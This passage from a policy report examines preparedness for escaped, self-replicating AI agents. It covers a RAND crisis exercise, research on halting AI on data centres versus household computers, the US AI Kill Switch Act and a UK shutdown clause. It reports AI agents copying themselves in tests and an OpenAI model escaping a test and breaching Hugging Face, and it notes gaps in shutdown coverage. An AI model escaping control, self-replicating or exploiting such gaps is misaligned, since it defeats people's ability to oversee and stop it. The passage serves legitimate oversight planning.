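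RAND has also tested how people might make decisions in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide.

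Participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. They therefore considered it very important to identify the source quickly. Delay would also give the agents time to multiply, since a population that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week.

Many participants said that existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That judgement deserves limited weight, because the agents in the scenario had already spread widely. The participants' list of what they would have wanted beforehand is more useful. It included people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system at short notice (many of whom now work at private companies), backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding compromised machines and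 shutting them down. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also recommends that AI developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

### Powers to switch computers off

How hard it would be to shut down an escaped AI depends mostly on where it is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward in data centres. They aren't sure shutdown is technically feasible if the AI has spread to personal computers, and even finding the copies might be impossible. To slow the spread, they suggest strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms.

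They also grade how ready various controls on computing are. Monitoring or restricting use at the data-centre level gets their highest grade, which means no technical obstacle remains. Controls built into chips and controls on consumer hardware get the lowest, which is for ideas without a working prototype yet. The controls that are ready therefore cover the machines that large models need, but largely don't cover small models on household devices.

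Recent legislative proposals have the same gap. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, suspend accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November and that its Democratic sponsor wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

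As drafted, the bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would update these definitions annually. A shutdown order could stop a file-only agent that used such a company's model, at least until the agent found another supplier. But small open models like the ones that copied themselves in Palisade's tests would probably fall below the limits, and a company can't switch off weights that other people have already downloaded.

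The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow compared with the threshold. A population that doubles every three days would grow 32-fold in that time. A separate bill would require reports within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the sponsor's website.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" wouldn't count. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in a test, so it might have been exempt. But the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out.

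British MPs have debated a broader power. A proposed clause, printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let the government give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. Read literally, the clause applies to AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it might not cover an agent that had quietly rented its own server.

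The clause would also require data centre operators to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last version of its own model, which suggests that the exercises could matter as much as the legal power.
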